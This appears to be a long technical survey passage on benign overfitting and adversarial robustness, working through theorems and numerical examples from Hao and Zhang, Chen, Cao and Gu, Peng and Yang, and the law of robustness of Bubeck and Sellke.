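The following numbers illustrate the mechanism. They come from standard approximations for independent Gaussian features, not from an experiment. The setup has $n$ = 1,000 training examples, one strong feature with variance 1 and true weight 1, and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.001 each (100 in total) and true weight zero. The noise variance is 1.

Only one feature counts as strong, so $k^* = 1$ and $R_1 = 100{,}000$. The formula above gives a noise contribution of $1/1000 + 1000/100{,}000 = 0.011$.

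The weak features also absorb part of the signal, so the fitted weight on the strong feature is $1000/(1000+100) \approx 0.91$ instead of 1. This adds about 0.008 to the standard risk, bringing it to about 0.02, even though the model exactly fits training noise of variance 1.

Each training input has a squared length of about 100 in the weak features, so fitting an error of size 1 with those features requires weights with a squared length of about 1/100. The inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the contributions of the 1,000 examples add up, and fitting the noise increases the squared length of the weights by about 10.

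A test input meets this large weight vector at nearly a right angle, which is why the standard risk stays low. But an attacker can choose the direction. Hao and Zhang, in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, write out the worst case. The attacker moves the input along $\hat\theta$, which changes the prediction by $\rho\|\hat\theta\|$, and picks the sign that adds to the existing error:

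$$\text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}\big(|x\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta^*)| + \rho\|\hat\theta\|\big)^2 \;\ge\; \rho^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \text{standard risk}.$$

The adversarial risk is at most twice the right-hand side. With $\rho = 0.5$, the extra 10 in the squared norm adds $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. The strong weight and the existing errors also contribute, bringing the total to about 3.1. The true function's adversarial risk is only 0.25, which comes from the attacker's ability to shift the strong feature.

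| Model | Standard risk | Squared norm of weights | Adversarial risk at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.02 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Ridge regression, moderate penalty | 0.055 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| Least squares on the strong feature only | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

The perturbation is about 5% of the length of a typical input, and it shifts each weak feature by about 5% of its standard deviation. A random perturbation of the same length would change the interpolator's prediction by about 0.005, while the attacker changes it by 1.65. Belkin and colleagues explained this contrast between random and targeted changes with small basins around wrong labels, but in the linear model it comes from a slope that is the same everywhere.

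The gap is far larger under the maximum norm, where the attacker's gain is $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for the true function and about 800 for the interpolator, so a shift of 0.0016 in every feature changes the true function's prediction by 0.0016 and the interpolator's by about 1.3.

An interpolator that minimizes a different norm would distribute the noise differently across its weights. Theorists know less about these interpolators. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for some of them, such as the one that minimizes the sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

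### When the adversarial risk grows without limit

Hao and Zhang prove that such an outcome is typical of benign overfitting in this model. Let $W$ be the total variance of the weak features. Fitting the noise makes the expected squared norm of the weights at least a constant times

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{W}.$$

In the example this ratio is $1000 \times 1/100 = 10$. Their Theorem 1 covers any sequence of problems in which overfitting is benign and the noise variance is much larger than $W/n$. As $n$ grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero, while its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed budget, however small. This happens even though the true function has bounded weights and is therefore robust. Without noise, the interpolator's weight vector is never longer than the true one.

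The condition on the noise is easy to meet, for a reason that is central to the theorem. The model keeps the signal only if $W$ is small compared with $n$ times the variance of the strong features, since otherwise it shrinks their weights. If those variances stay fixed, $W/n$ must go to zero, so any constant amount of noise is eventually much larger than $W/n$. Overfitting is therefore benign only when the weak features have little total variance, and fitting errors with such features takes large weights.

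Increasing the data to 10,000 examples and the number of weak features to ten million, where the features have a total variance of 300, lowers the standard risk from 0.02 to about 0.002 but raises the adversarial risk at $\rho = 0.5$ from 3.1 to about 8.8.

More weak features can also make the model more robust. If the example keeps its 1,000 training inputs but has a million weak features of variance 0.001 each, $W$ is 1,000 and the noise adds only about 1 to the squared norm. The adversarial risk drops to about 1.1. But the fitted strong weight falls to 0.5 and the standard risk rises to 0.25, so overfitting is no longer benign. Whether larger models are more or less robust therefore depends on which quantity stays fixed. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as a surprise partly because the law of robustness, a result on how many parameters smooth interpolation requires, had suggested that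 overparameterization would help.

### What ridge regression can and cannot repair

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, so it no longer fits the noise exactly. Since the squared norm is what the attacker exploits, this is the obvious remedy. Theorem 2 of Hao and Zhang limits what it can achieve. For every choice of the penalty,

$$\frac{\text{standard risk of ridge}}{\|\theta^*\|^2 \times \text{standard risk of the interpolator}} \;+\; \frac{\text{adversarial risk of ridge}}{\rho^2} \;\to\; \infty.$$

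Either the adversarial risk or the ratio of the standard risk to the interpolator's grows without limit. The theorem also requires that the variances of the features and the true weights both fall off slowly, and that the noise not be too large relative to the signal. Hao and Zhang also note that the trade-off can disappear when the true weights are very small, because heavy shrinkage then does little harm.

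Hao and Zhang's summary of the theorem, that the two risks cannot both be small, is stronger than what they prove, because the first term is a ratio of two numbers that may both tend to zero. In models like the worked example, a suitable penalty keeps the squared norm below about 2 and the standard risk at most about $W/n$, which still goes to zero, though more slowly than the interpolator's standard risk. In the table, a moderate penalty (0.2 in their scaling) cuts the adversarial risk from 3.1 to 0.74 and raises the standard risk from 0.02 to 0.055, a tradeoff many users would accept.

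The method in the last row of the table avoids the trade-off by discarding the weak features before fitting. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that such a truncated model can be accurate and robust when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly. They object that in practice nobody knows, in general, where to set the cutoff. When the true weights are spread over many features, any cutoff also discards signal.

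### From linear regression to wide neural networks

The neural tangent kernel approximates a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. The approximation is accurate when training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they could not apply their theorem directly to this case, because the theorem requires features built from independent components and the kernel's features are not built that way.

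Hao and Zhang avoid the difficulty for networks with one hidden layer by showing that the matrix of similarities between training inputs is nearly linear in high dimensions. They again find that the standard risk goes to zero and the adversarial risk goes to infinity. Their proof sketch equates the adversarial risk with $\rho^2$ times the squared gradient of the network's output, but for networks this is generally only an approximation for small perturbation budgets.

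The assumptions are also far from practice. The input dimension must be much larger than the number of training examples, but CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as coordinates per image. The number of hidden units must be much larger than the square of the input dimension, which for CIFAR-10 images means well over nine million. The theorem shows that the mechanism can operate in a network, but it does not cover the image classifiers whose vulnerability the general proofs did not explain.

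### Linear classifiers that fit wrong labels and stay robust

Chen, Cao and Gu seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. Their data form two clusters in $d$ dimensions. An input with true label $y = \pm 1$ is $x = y\mu + \xi$, where the vector $\mu$ is the signal and $\xi$ is random noise of roughly unit size in each coordinate. At most a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, and these errors may depend on the input. They study a linear classifier trained adversarially on these data until it fits every label.

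For Euclidean perturbations, after long enough training, the adversarial risk is at most

$$\eta + \exp\left(-c\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2 - 4\rho\|\mu\|}{(c'+\rho)\sqrt d} - \rho\right)^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Test labels contain the same noise, so $\eta$ is about the best any classifier can do. The theorem requires $d$ to be much larger than both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2$, and $\eta$ to be below a small constant. With $n$ and the budget fixed, the second term vanishes as $d$ grows if $\|\mu\|$ grows like $d^r$ for some $r$ above 1/4 and no more than 1/2.

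The lower limit on $r$ appeared in their simulations with 50 examples. Adversarial risk fell steadily with $\|\mu\| = d^{0.3}$ and $d^{0.4}$, but with $\|\mu\| = d^{0.2}$ it fell at first and then rose again. Training error was zero in every case. Small networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly.

A simple linear classifier takes as its weight vector the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label. The first step of Chen, Cao and Gu's training algorithm gives exactly this direction. Suppose there are 50 examples, five of them mislabelled, in $d = 10^6$ dimensions, with $\|\mu\| = d^{0.3} \approx 63$. When the classifier scores a mislabelled input, that input's own term contributes its squared length, about a million, in favour of the wrong label. The other 49 examples together contribute only about 160,000 against it, so the classifier fits all five wrong labels.

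On average, a new input lies about 21 units on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the random variation around that average is 1 unit, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot change the prediction. Fitting the training set does reduce the distance, which would be 63 units for the ideal classifier. But most of the reduction comes from memorizing the random part $\xi$ of every input, whatever its label. With 50 correct labels, the distance would still be only 26 units.

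The same overfitting becomes harmful when the signal is weaker. With $\|\mu\| \approx 16$, or $d^{0.2}$, the average distance is 1.4 units. The classifier then gets about 8% of true labels wrong on unperturbed inputs, 18% with a perturbation budget of 0.5 and 34% with a budget of 1.

### Why the two results are compatible

Chen, Cao and Gu use adversarial training and Hao and Zhang do not, but this difference matters little for Euclidean perturbations. Adversarial training of a linear classifier converges towards the direction that keeps all perturbed training inputs as far as possible from the boundary. A worst-case Euclidean perturbation of size $\rho$ reduces every input's distance from the boundary by exactly $\rho$, so the best direction is the same as without perturbations, and ordinary training would produce the same robust classifier in the long run.

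In regression, adversarial training with a small budget also doesn't change the solution. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that when there are more features than examples, it returns the minimum-norm interpolator as long as the training budget is below a threshold that can be computed from the data. In the worked example the threshold is about 0.1, so adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 would give the same weights as before and the same adversarial risk of 3.1.

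Above the threshold, the solution stops interpolating and comes to resemble ridge regression. It then gains robustness by not fitting the noise. Even a large training budget does not make overparameterized regression ideal. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* describes earlier calculations for adversarially trained linear models. In these calculations, standard risk is lowest with more parameters than examples, but overparameterized models no longer reach the lowest adversarial risk once attacks become strong.

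The difference between regression and classification matters more. Classification depends only on the sign of the score, while regression also depends on its size. The data of Chen, Cao and Gu have one strong feature with variance $\|\mu\|^2$ and nearly $d$ weak ones with a total variance of about $d$. Because $d$ is much larger than $n\|\mu\|^2$, a regression model fitted to the labels would shrink the signal badly, to about a sixth of its proper size in the example with 50 inputs. By the criteria of Bartlett and colleagues, its overfitting would not be benign. The shrinkage does not harm the classifier, so it can tolerate weak features with a huge total variance, and these let it fit wrong labels with small weights.

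In the same terms, the noise condition of Hao and Zhang's theorem fails. With 50 examples in a million dimensions, $W/n$ is about 20,000, while the noise in labels of $\pm 1$ has a variance of at most 1. Hao and Zhang attribute the disagreement to Chen, Cao and Gu's assumption of a low noise level. The noise is low only relative to $W/n$, since the share of wrong labels stays constant and was 10% in the simulations.

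Predicting only the sign does not guarantee robustness, however. If the regression model in the worked example were used to classify inputs by the sign of its prediction, an attacker with budget $\rho = 0.5$ could flip its answer on about 93% of inputs, compared with 38% for the true function. The strong feature in that example has a standard deviation of 1, only twice the budget. In Chen, Cao and Gu's theorem, the distance between the class centres, $2\|\mu\|$, grows with the dimension while the budget stays bounded, so the attack becomes weaker relative to the signal. Whether fitted noise matters thus depends on the ratio of the budget to the signal strength and the ratio of the label noise variance to $W/n$.

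### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight them. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified model with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. In their data, one patch contains a signal vector and the others contain Gaussian noise. The signal vector has length $\|\mu\|$ and differs between the two classes.

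They find two regimes in which adversarial training drives the training loss to nearly zero and the adversarial risk on new inputs is also small. When the perturbation budget is well below $\|\mu\|$, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the model's width, the attention mechanism learns to pick out the signal, much as in ordinary training. With larger budgets, the perturbations prevent the attention mechanism from learning, all patches get nearly equal weight, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still succeed, but it needs a clearer signal or more data, and training takes longer in proportion to the number of patches.

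Once the budget reaches $\|\mu\|$, they prove that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 25%. A simple argument gives a stronger bound. The two signal vectors are perpendicular, so an attacker with a budget of $0.71\|\mu\|$ can move both to the point halfway between them. The classes then look identical, and any classifier errs on at least half the inputs. A model that overfits can therefore be robust only below that budget, whatever its architecture. As in Chen, Cao and Gu's theorem, the size of the perturbation relative to the signal is decisive.

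Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested their predictions on synthetic data and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added Gaussian pixel noise. On the synthetic data, accuracy under attack was high when the number of training examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio was large enough, as the theorem predicts, and the results on real images were similar. Zhang, Ding and colleagues contrast their result with Hao and Zhang's, but the two concern different kinds of noise. In the transformer model, all the noise is in the image patches and every label is correct, so the theorem does not show that a transformer can fit wrong labels and remain robust.

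## Limits that hold for every regression method that fits noisy data

Hao and Zhang's result that risk diverges applies to one method, the minimum-norm interpolator in linear models. Another method might fit the same noisy labels with less damage to robustness. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang work out how well the best such method can do. They find that every such method loses some robustness, and that the size of the loss depends on how many training points lie within the attacker's reach. A second group of results, the laws of robustness, gives the minimum steepness a function needs to fit noise with a limited number of parameters.

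### The cost of fitting noise

In Peng and Yang's setting, the inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density bounded above and below by positive constants. The label of an input $X$ is $Y = f^*(X) + \xi$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The true function belongs to a Hölder class, a set of functions with a given smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta$ up to 1, this means $|f^*(x)-f^*(z)| \le H\|x-z\|^\beta$ for a fixed constant $H$. For larger $\beta$, $f^*$ also has bounded derivatives, and its highest-order derivatives satisfy a similar condition. Both risks again measure squared error.

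Since $f^*$ is unknown, Peng and Yang judge a method by its risk on whichever function in the class suits it worst. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any method achieves. If methods are free to leave labels unfitted, the minimax adversarial risk is, up to constant factors,

$$\rho^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term arises because the true function can change within the perturbation budget. The second is the usual error of estimating a function from $n$ noisy examples.

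A method fits to within $\delta$ if its prediction at every training input differs from the recorded label by at most $\delta$, so $\delta = 0$ is interpolation. This requirement adds a third term to the minimax risk:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\rho}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For each input $x$, the term takes the largest noise value among the training points within reach, subtracts the tolerance $\delta$ and squares the result.

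To prove that no method can avoid this vulnerability, suppose the true function is zero everywhere. Each label is then pure noise $\xi_i$, and a method that fits the $i$-th label to within $\delta$ must predict a value of size at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$ at that point. The attacker moves the input to the training point within reach that has the largest $|\xi_i|$. The argument doesn't depend on the training procedure or the architecture.

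To show that the increase in adversarial risk need not be larger, Peng and Yang take a good estimator that does not interpolate and change its predictions only at the training points, just enough to bring each one within $\delta$ of its label. A smooth version, which spreads each change over a tiny neighbourhood, works equally well. As with the classifier that errs only at its mislabelled training points, these changes raise the risk under attack but barely affect the standard risk.

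### Loose, moderate and tight fits

If the tolerance $\delta$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the third term is negligible and the method can be as robust as any other. Peng and Yang describe this as mild interpolation that does no harm, but such a method hardly fits the noise. The largest of 50,000 Gaussian noise values is typically between four and five standard deviations, so with a tolerance of $5\sigma$ the true function itself would usually count as fitting the data.

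A few noise values still exceed a moderate tolerance $\delta$, which may grow with $n$ but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. At $\delta = 3\sigma$, for example, the noise exceeds $\delta$ in about 135 of 50,000 labels. These few are enough to make the adversarial risk fall more slowly than any power of $n$ once $\rho$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$.

A tight fit is one where $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, which includes exact interpolation. The result then depends on $n\rho^d$, which is roughly the number of training points that the attacker can reach:

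- When $n\rho^d$ is close to zero, the extra term is of order $n\rho^d$. Most inputs have no training point in reach, and the rest suffer an error of about the size of the noise.
- When $n\rho^d$ is around 1 or more, the adversarial risk no longer goes to zero, however large the training set.
- When $n\rho^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the risk grows like $\log(n\rho^d)$, because the largest of many noise values keeps increasing with their number.

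The threshold between convergence and failure is therefore a perturbation budget of order $n^{-1/d}$, about the typical distance between neighbouring training points. When the budget is far enough above this threshold, a method that fits the data tightly does worse than always predicting zero, which has bounded adversarial risk.

### Why more data can hurt and more dimensions can help

As in the nearest-neighbour example, more data put more noise within the attacker's reach. In one dimension, with $\rho = 0.01$ and 1,000 training points, an attacker can reach about 20 of them, and the largest squared noise value among them averages about $4.9\sigma^2$. With 10,000 training points, the attacker can reach about 200, and the average rises to about $9\sigma^2$. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". It affects only methods that fit the noise, since more data never worsen the rate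 for a method that averages the noise away.

Extra dimensions have the opposite effect because they spread out the training points. With 1,000 points and constants ignored, the threshold $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.5 in ten. The fitted noise is therefore farther from a typical input in high dimensions, but the true function is much harder to learn. For $\beta = 1$, the usual estimation term rises from 0.01 in one dimension to 0.32 in ten.

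### Simulations and a test on car data

Peng and Yang tested the theory on functions of one variable. In their Case 1, the true function is $x^3-x$ on the interval from −2 to 2, with noise variance 0.5 and 80 training points. They compared a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to nearby points and smooths over the noise, with several methods that fit the labels more closely. Two of these are the local polynomial estimator with its predictions altered only at the training points. A third is a singular-kernel interpolator, which averages nearby labels with unbounded weights, following Belkin and colleagues. Another is a minimum-norm network, which has one hidden layer and the smallest weights that fit every label. The table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions.

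| Method | Largest training error allowed | Loss at ρ = 0 | Loss at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, altered at training points | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, altered at training points | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

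The first three rows give the clearest comparison because these methods agree everywhere except at 80 isolated points. Fitting the noise at those points therefore accounts for the whole increase from 0.158 to 0.489. The singular-kernel interpolator overfits benignly, but its loss rises almost ninefold under attack. The network's result of 2.639 is less certain, with a standard error of 2.155. Its loss was also high before any attack, so its overfitting was not benign.

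In Case 2, with a different true function and $\rho = 0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel interpolator's loss from 1.233 to 2.246. The interpolator's losses are close to what the theory predicts. The attacker can reach about 4 training points in the smaller set and 15 in the larger one, and the largest squared noise value among them averages about 1.2 and 2.2, respectively.

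Peng and Yang used a real dataset, Auto MPG, which records the fuel consumption and other features of 392 cars. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. When the network used only weight and horsepower as inputs, the median standard error on test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 after 30 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.681 after 1,000. The adversarial error at $\rho = 0.1$ more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The adversarial error was lowest after 20 epochs, and the standard error was lowest after 30.

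With all the predictors as inputs, the adversarial error grew less. This fits the theory, since 300 training points give a threshold of about 0.06 in two dimensions and 0.44 in seven. But the additional inputs carry information about fuel consumption, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. The experiment does not isolate the effect of label noise either, because a network that trains for longer may become steeper for other reasons, and there is no comparison with noise-free labels. The perturbation budget is also large, at a tenth of each input's full range.

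### What the theory implies for image classifiers

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterized deep networks are "fundamentally incapable of achieving robustness". Their corollary covers any network whose squared errors sum over the training set to at most a constant times $\sigma^2$. Such a network fits every label tightly, so the lower bounds for tight fits apply to it. The corollary is correct, but it describes the limit as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, and image datasets are far from that limit.

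For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the threshold is, ignoring constants,

$$50{,}000^{-1/3072} \approx 0.996$$

on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. At the common budget of 8/255, $n\rho^d$ is below $10^{-3600}$, so the extra cost of fitting noise is practically zero.

The same assumptions also imply that no method can learn to classify these images. For $\beta = 1$ the estimation term is $50{,}000^{-2/3074}$, or about 0.99, whether or not the method is robust. Networks do learn from CIFAR-10, so smoothness over a 3,072-dimensional cube cannot be the right description. The data may instead lie near a surface of much lower dimension $k$, in which case the threshold might be closer to $n^{-1/k}$. Peng and Yang do not prove a result for such data, since they assume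 that the inputs fill the cube.

For the threshold to be as low as 8/255 with 50,000 images, $k$ would have to be about three or four. That is slightly less demanding than the dimension below 2 that the covering theorems for classifiers required, but hardly more plausible for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates of intrinsic dimension slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, which would put the thresholds at about a third and two thirds of the pixel scale. The MNIST threshold is close to 0.3, a large budget that researchers do use for that dataset. The asymptotic result gives almost no information about small perturbations of natural photographs.

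### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke approach the problem through the size of the model. Suppose a class of functions has $p$ adjustable parameters, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level is $\sigma^2$, the average variance of the label given the input. A function fits below the noise level by $\varepsilon$ if its mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$. With high probability, every function in the class that does so has a Lipschitz constant of at least

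$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are ordinarily enough to fit $n$ labels, but with only $n$ parameters the Lipschitz constant must be of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it bounded takes about $nd$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that this is one reason why large networks are useful.

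The required steepness depends fairly weakly on the noise rate. If the true labels are ±1 and a fraction $\eta$ of them are flipped, then $\sigma^2 = 4\eta(1-\eta)$. For an exact fit, $\varepsilon = \sigma^2$ and the bound is proportional to $\sigma$. Cutting the noise rate from 10% to 1% lowers $\sigma$ from 0.6 to 0.2, so the required steepness falls only by a factor of about three.

The theorem assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, a property that makes smooth functions almost constant in high dimension. For inputs of dimension $d$, it requires that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differ from its mean by at least $t$ with probability at most $2\exp(-dt^2/(2cL^2))$, where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. With $d = 3{,}072$, $L = 1$ and $c = 1$, a deviation of at least 0.1 has a probability of less than one in a million. Points spread evenly over a sphere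 have this property, as do suitably scaled Gaussian inputs. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, so the data can contain several classes.

### Where label noise enters the proof

Write each label as $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where $g(x_i)$ is the expected label and $z_i$ is the noise. The mean squared training error of a function $f$ is then

$$\frac1n\sum z_i^2 \;+\; \frac2n\sum z_i\,(g(x_i)-f(x_i)) \;+\; \frac1n\sum (g(x_i)-f(x_i))^2.$$

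The first sum is close to $\sigma^2$, and the last cannot be negative. The noise is unrelated to $g$, so the part of the middle sum that contains $g$ is close to zero. The total can fall to $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ only if $f$ follows the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that in this case, with high probability,

$$\frac1n\sum f(x_i)\,z_i \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

A function chosen independently of the data is very unlikely to satisfy this inequality. By isoperimetry, its values stay close to their mean, and a nearly constant function cannot match noise that is positive at some points and negative at others. The probability that it satisfies the inequality is about $\exp(-\varepsilon^2nd/L^2)$, omitting constants.

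The training algorithm, however, chooses the function after seeing the data. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If $e^p$ times the probability for a single function is still tiny, then probably no function in the class fits the noise. One can fit it only if $p$ is at least about $\varepsilon^2nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law. (The factor $1/\sigma$ in the law comes from a refinement for small noise.)

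The argument requires noise, because without it $g$ itself might be smooth, belong to the class and fit every label. Bubeck and Sellke think that similar laws may hold for noise-free data, but that proving them would require analyzing how learning algorithms behave. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. Peng and Yang's car experiment, in which robustness was best after very few epochs, is consistent with this.

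Higher dimension raises the bound in this law, whereas in Peng and Yang's theory it kept the fitted noise out of the attacker's reach. The two results are consistent once we account for the number of parameters. High-dimensional space has room for a gentle bump around each training point, but specifying where the bumps are takes $d$ numbers per point. For points on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function from such bumps using $n(d+1)$ parameters. It fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, and has a bounded Lipschitz constant.

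### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with adversarial training experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues (2018). In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and was about 95% at three million. For 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests that networks need one to ten million parameters, while the rule of one parameter per example suggests tens of thousands. The law's range is closer to the experimental results, though the jump happened below it.

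Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet, which has 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that had been trained robustly by 2021 had between 100 million and one billion. The estimate assumes an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000. With the published effective dimension of 40, models would need only about 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. Bubeck and Sellke explain that data concentrated in a small region behave as though their dimension were higher, but they have no measurement of the right value, and they call the whole discussion "highly speculative".

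The numbers also depend on what counts as noise. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke interpret $\sigma^2$ as the couple of percent of the problem that is difficult for good models. Some of those images may be ambiguous or unusual but correctly labeled, so a match between the law and the experiments would not show that wrong labels were responsible. The theorem also measures distance with the Euclidean norm, while the MNIST experiments used the maximum norm. Taken literally, the constants in the formal theorem would require about 390,000 examples at 10% label noise and 95% confidence, more than six times the size of MNIST. The law is better evidence about how steepness scales than about any particular network.

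### Why a steep function need not be a vulnerable one

A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, while its adversarial risk is an average over the inputs that occur. A function that is steep only where almost no test input comes near can therefore have a large Lipschitz constant and a small adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal's classifier that errs only at isolated training points on a high-dimensional sphere is an extreme case, because it jumps at every wrong label but has negligible adversarial risk. Bubeck and Sellke similarly observe that an interpolating function's average squared slope can be exponentially small even when its largest slope is not, so their law would be false if it referred to the average.

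A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a low adversarial risk either. The function built from gentle bumps fits every training label, but on a sphere in high dimension a new input is almost certain to lie outside all the bumps. The function returns zero there whatever the true label is, so its predictions are poor even though an attacker cannot change them much.

The minimum slope required by the law may change predictions only modestly. For a network with ten million parameters and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 4 when inputs have a length of about 1. A perturbation of 5% of that length would change a score on the scale from −1 to 1 by about 0.2 at the steepest point, which can flip an uncertain answer but not a confident one. Real networks may be much steeper than this minimum, but the law does not show that label noise is the cause.

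### Later versions of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the distribution. They proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any inputs in a bounded region, which is smaller than the original bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They infer that $n$ parameters may be enough for smooth fitting, and they cite networks that fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 robustly with about a million parameters. But a weaker lower bound does not prove that smaller networks succeed. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of $nd$ parameters would also give a million if CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 20, so the example is not evidence for one estimate over the other.

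Their second theorem holds for any model, whatever its number of parameters. A function that fits the data at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise level has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ lower than the lowest possible test error. For functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ in $d$ dimensions, the gap between the two errors is at most of order $L\,n^{-1/d}$, so $L$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon\,n^{1/d}$. This bound is the counterpart of Peng and Yang's threshold, because a function with slope $n^{1/d}$ can change by about 1 over a distance of $n^{-1/d}$. The bound is equally uninformative for raw images, since $50{,}000^{1/3072}$ is about 1.004.

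Wu and colleagues also describe a curse of big data and a blessing of dimensionality. They suggest that practitioners with very large datasets might discard some examples or add input features to spread the data out. Discarding examples conflicts with another of their theorems, under which some distributions require exponentially many examples before any method with a bounded Lipschitz constant can learn them. Methods that don't fit the noise, such as the local polynomials in Peng and Yang's simulations, need neither remedy.

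Other researchers have extended the law to losses used in classification. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) covers a family that includes squared error and common classification losses. The proof uses the fact that the expected label is the best prediction under every loss in this family, so a model must be fitting noise if its training error is below the noise level for that loss. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a law for classifiers that again requires about $nd$ parameters. With fewer, a classifier that fits its training data must have either a steep score or low confidence in its predictions.

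*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) replaces the isoperimetry assumption with a weaker form of concentration. For mixtures of different groups, it also replaces the worst group's constant with a weighted average across groups, which matters for images because some classes vary much more than others.

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ to fit $n$ noisy labels, however large its weights. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes weights of limited size. They showed that some such limit is necessary for networks with one more layer, because a single parameter with an enormous range can encode a vast number of functions. Shmalo (2026) proves the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear units such as ReLU in *A law of robustness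 for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*.

The proof uses the fact that each unit in such a network creates a kink along a flat boundary. Kinks along different boundaries cannot cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant has only small kinks, whatever the original weights were. This limits how many distinct smooth functions the network can represent. The result does not settle Paleka and Sanyal's conjecture, because Shmalo shows only that the function is steep somewhere, while the conjecture requires many inputs to be vulnerable.

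### Attempts to connect steepness with robust test error

Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between their law and robust generalization, meaning low error on perturbed test inputs, as "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, offer a partial answer. Let $\hat R_0$ be the mean squared training error without an attack. A perturbation of size $\rho$ changes the prediction of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ by at most $L\rho$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho)^2$. The test error against noisy labels is at least $\sigma^2$ with or without an attack. Therefore

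$$\text{test error under attack} - \text{training error under attack} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With 10% flipped labels, an exact fit, $L = 5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the gap is at least $0.36 - 0.0625$, or about 0.30. So a model that has fitted noise can look far more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

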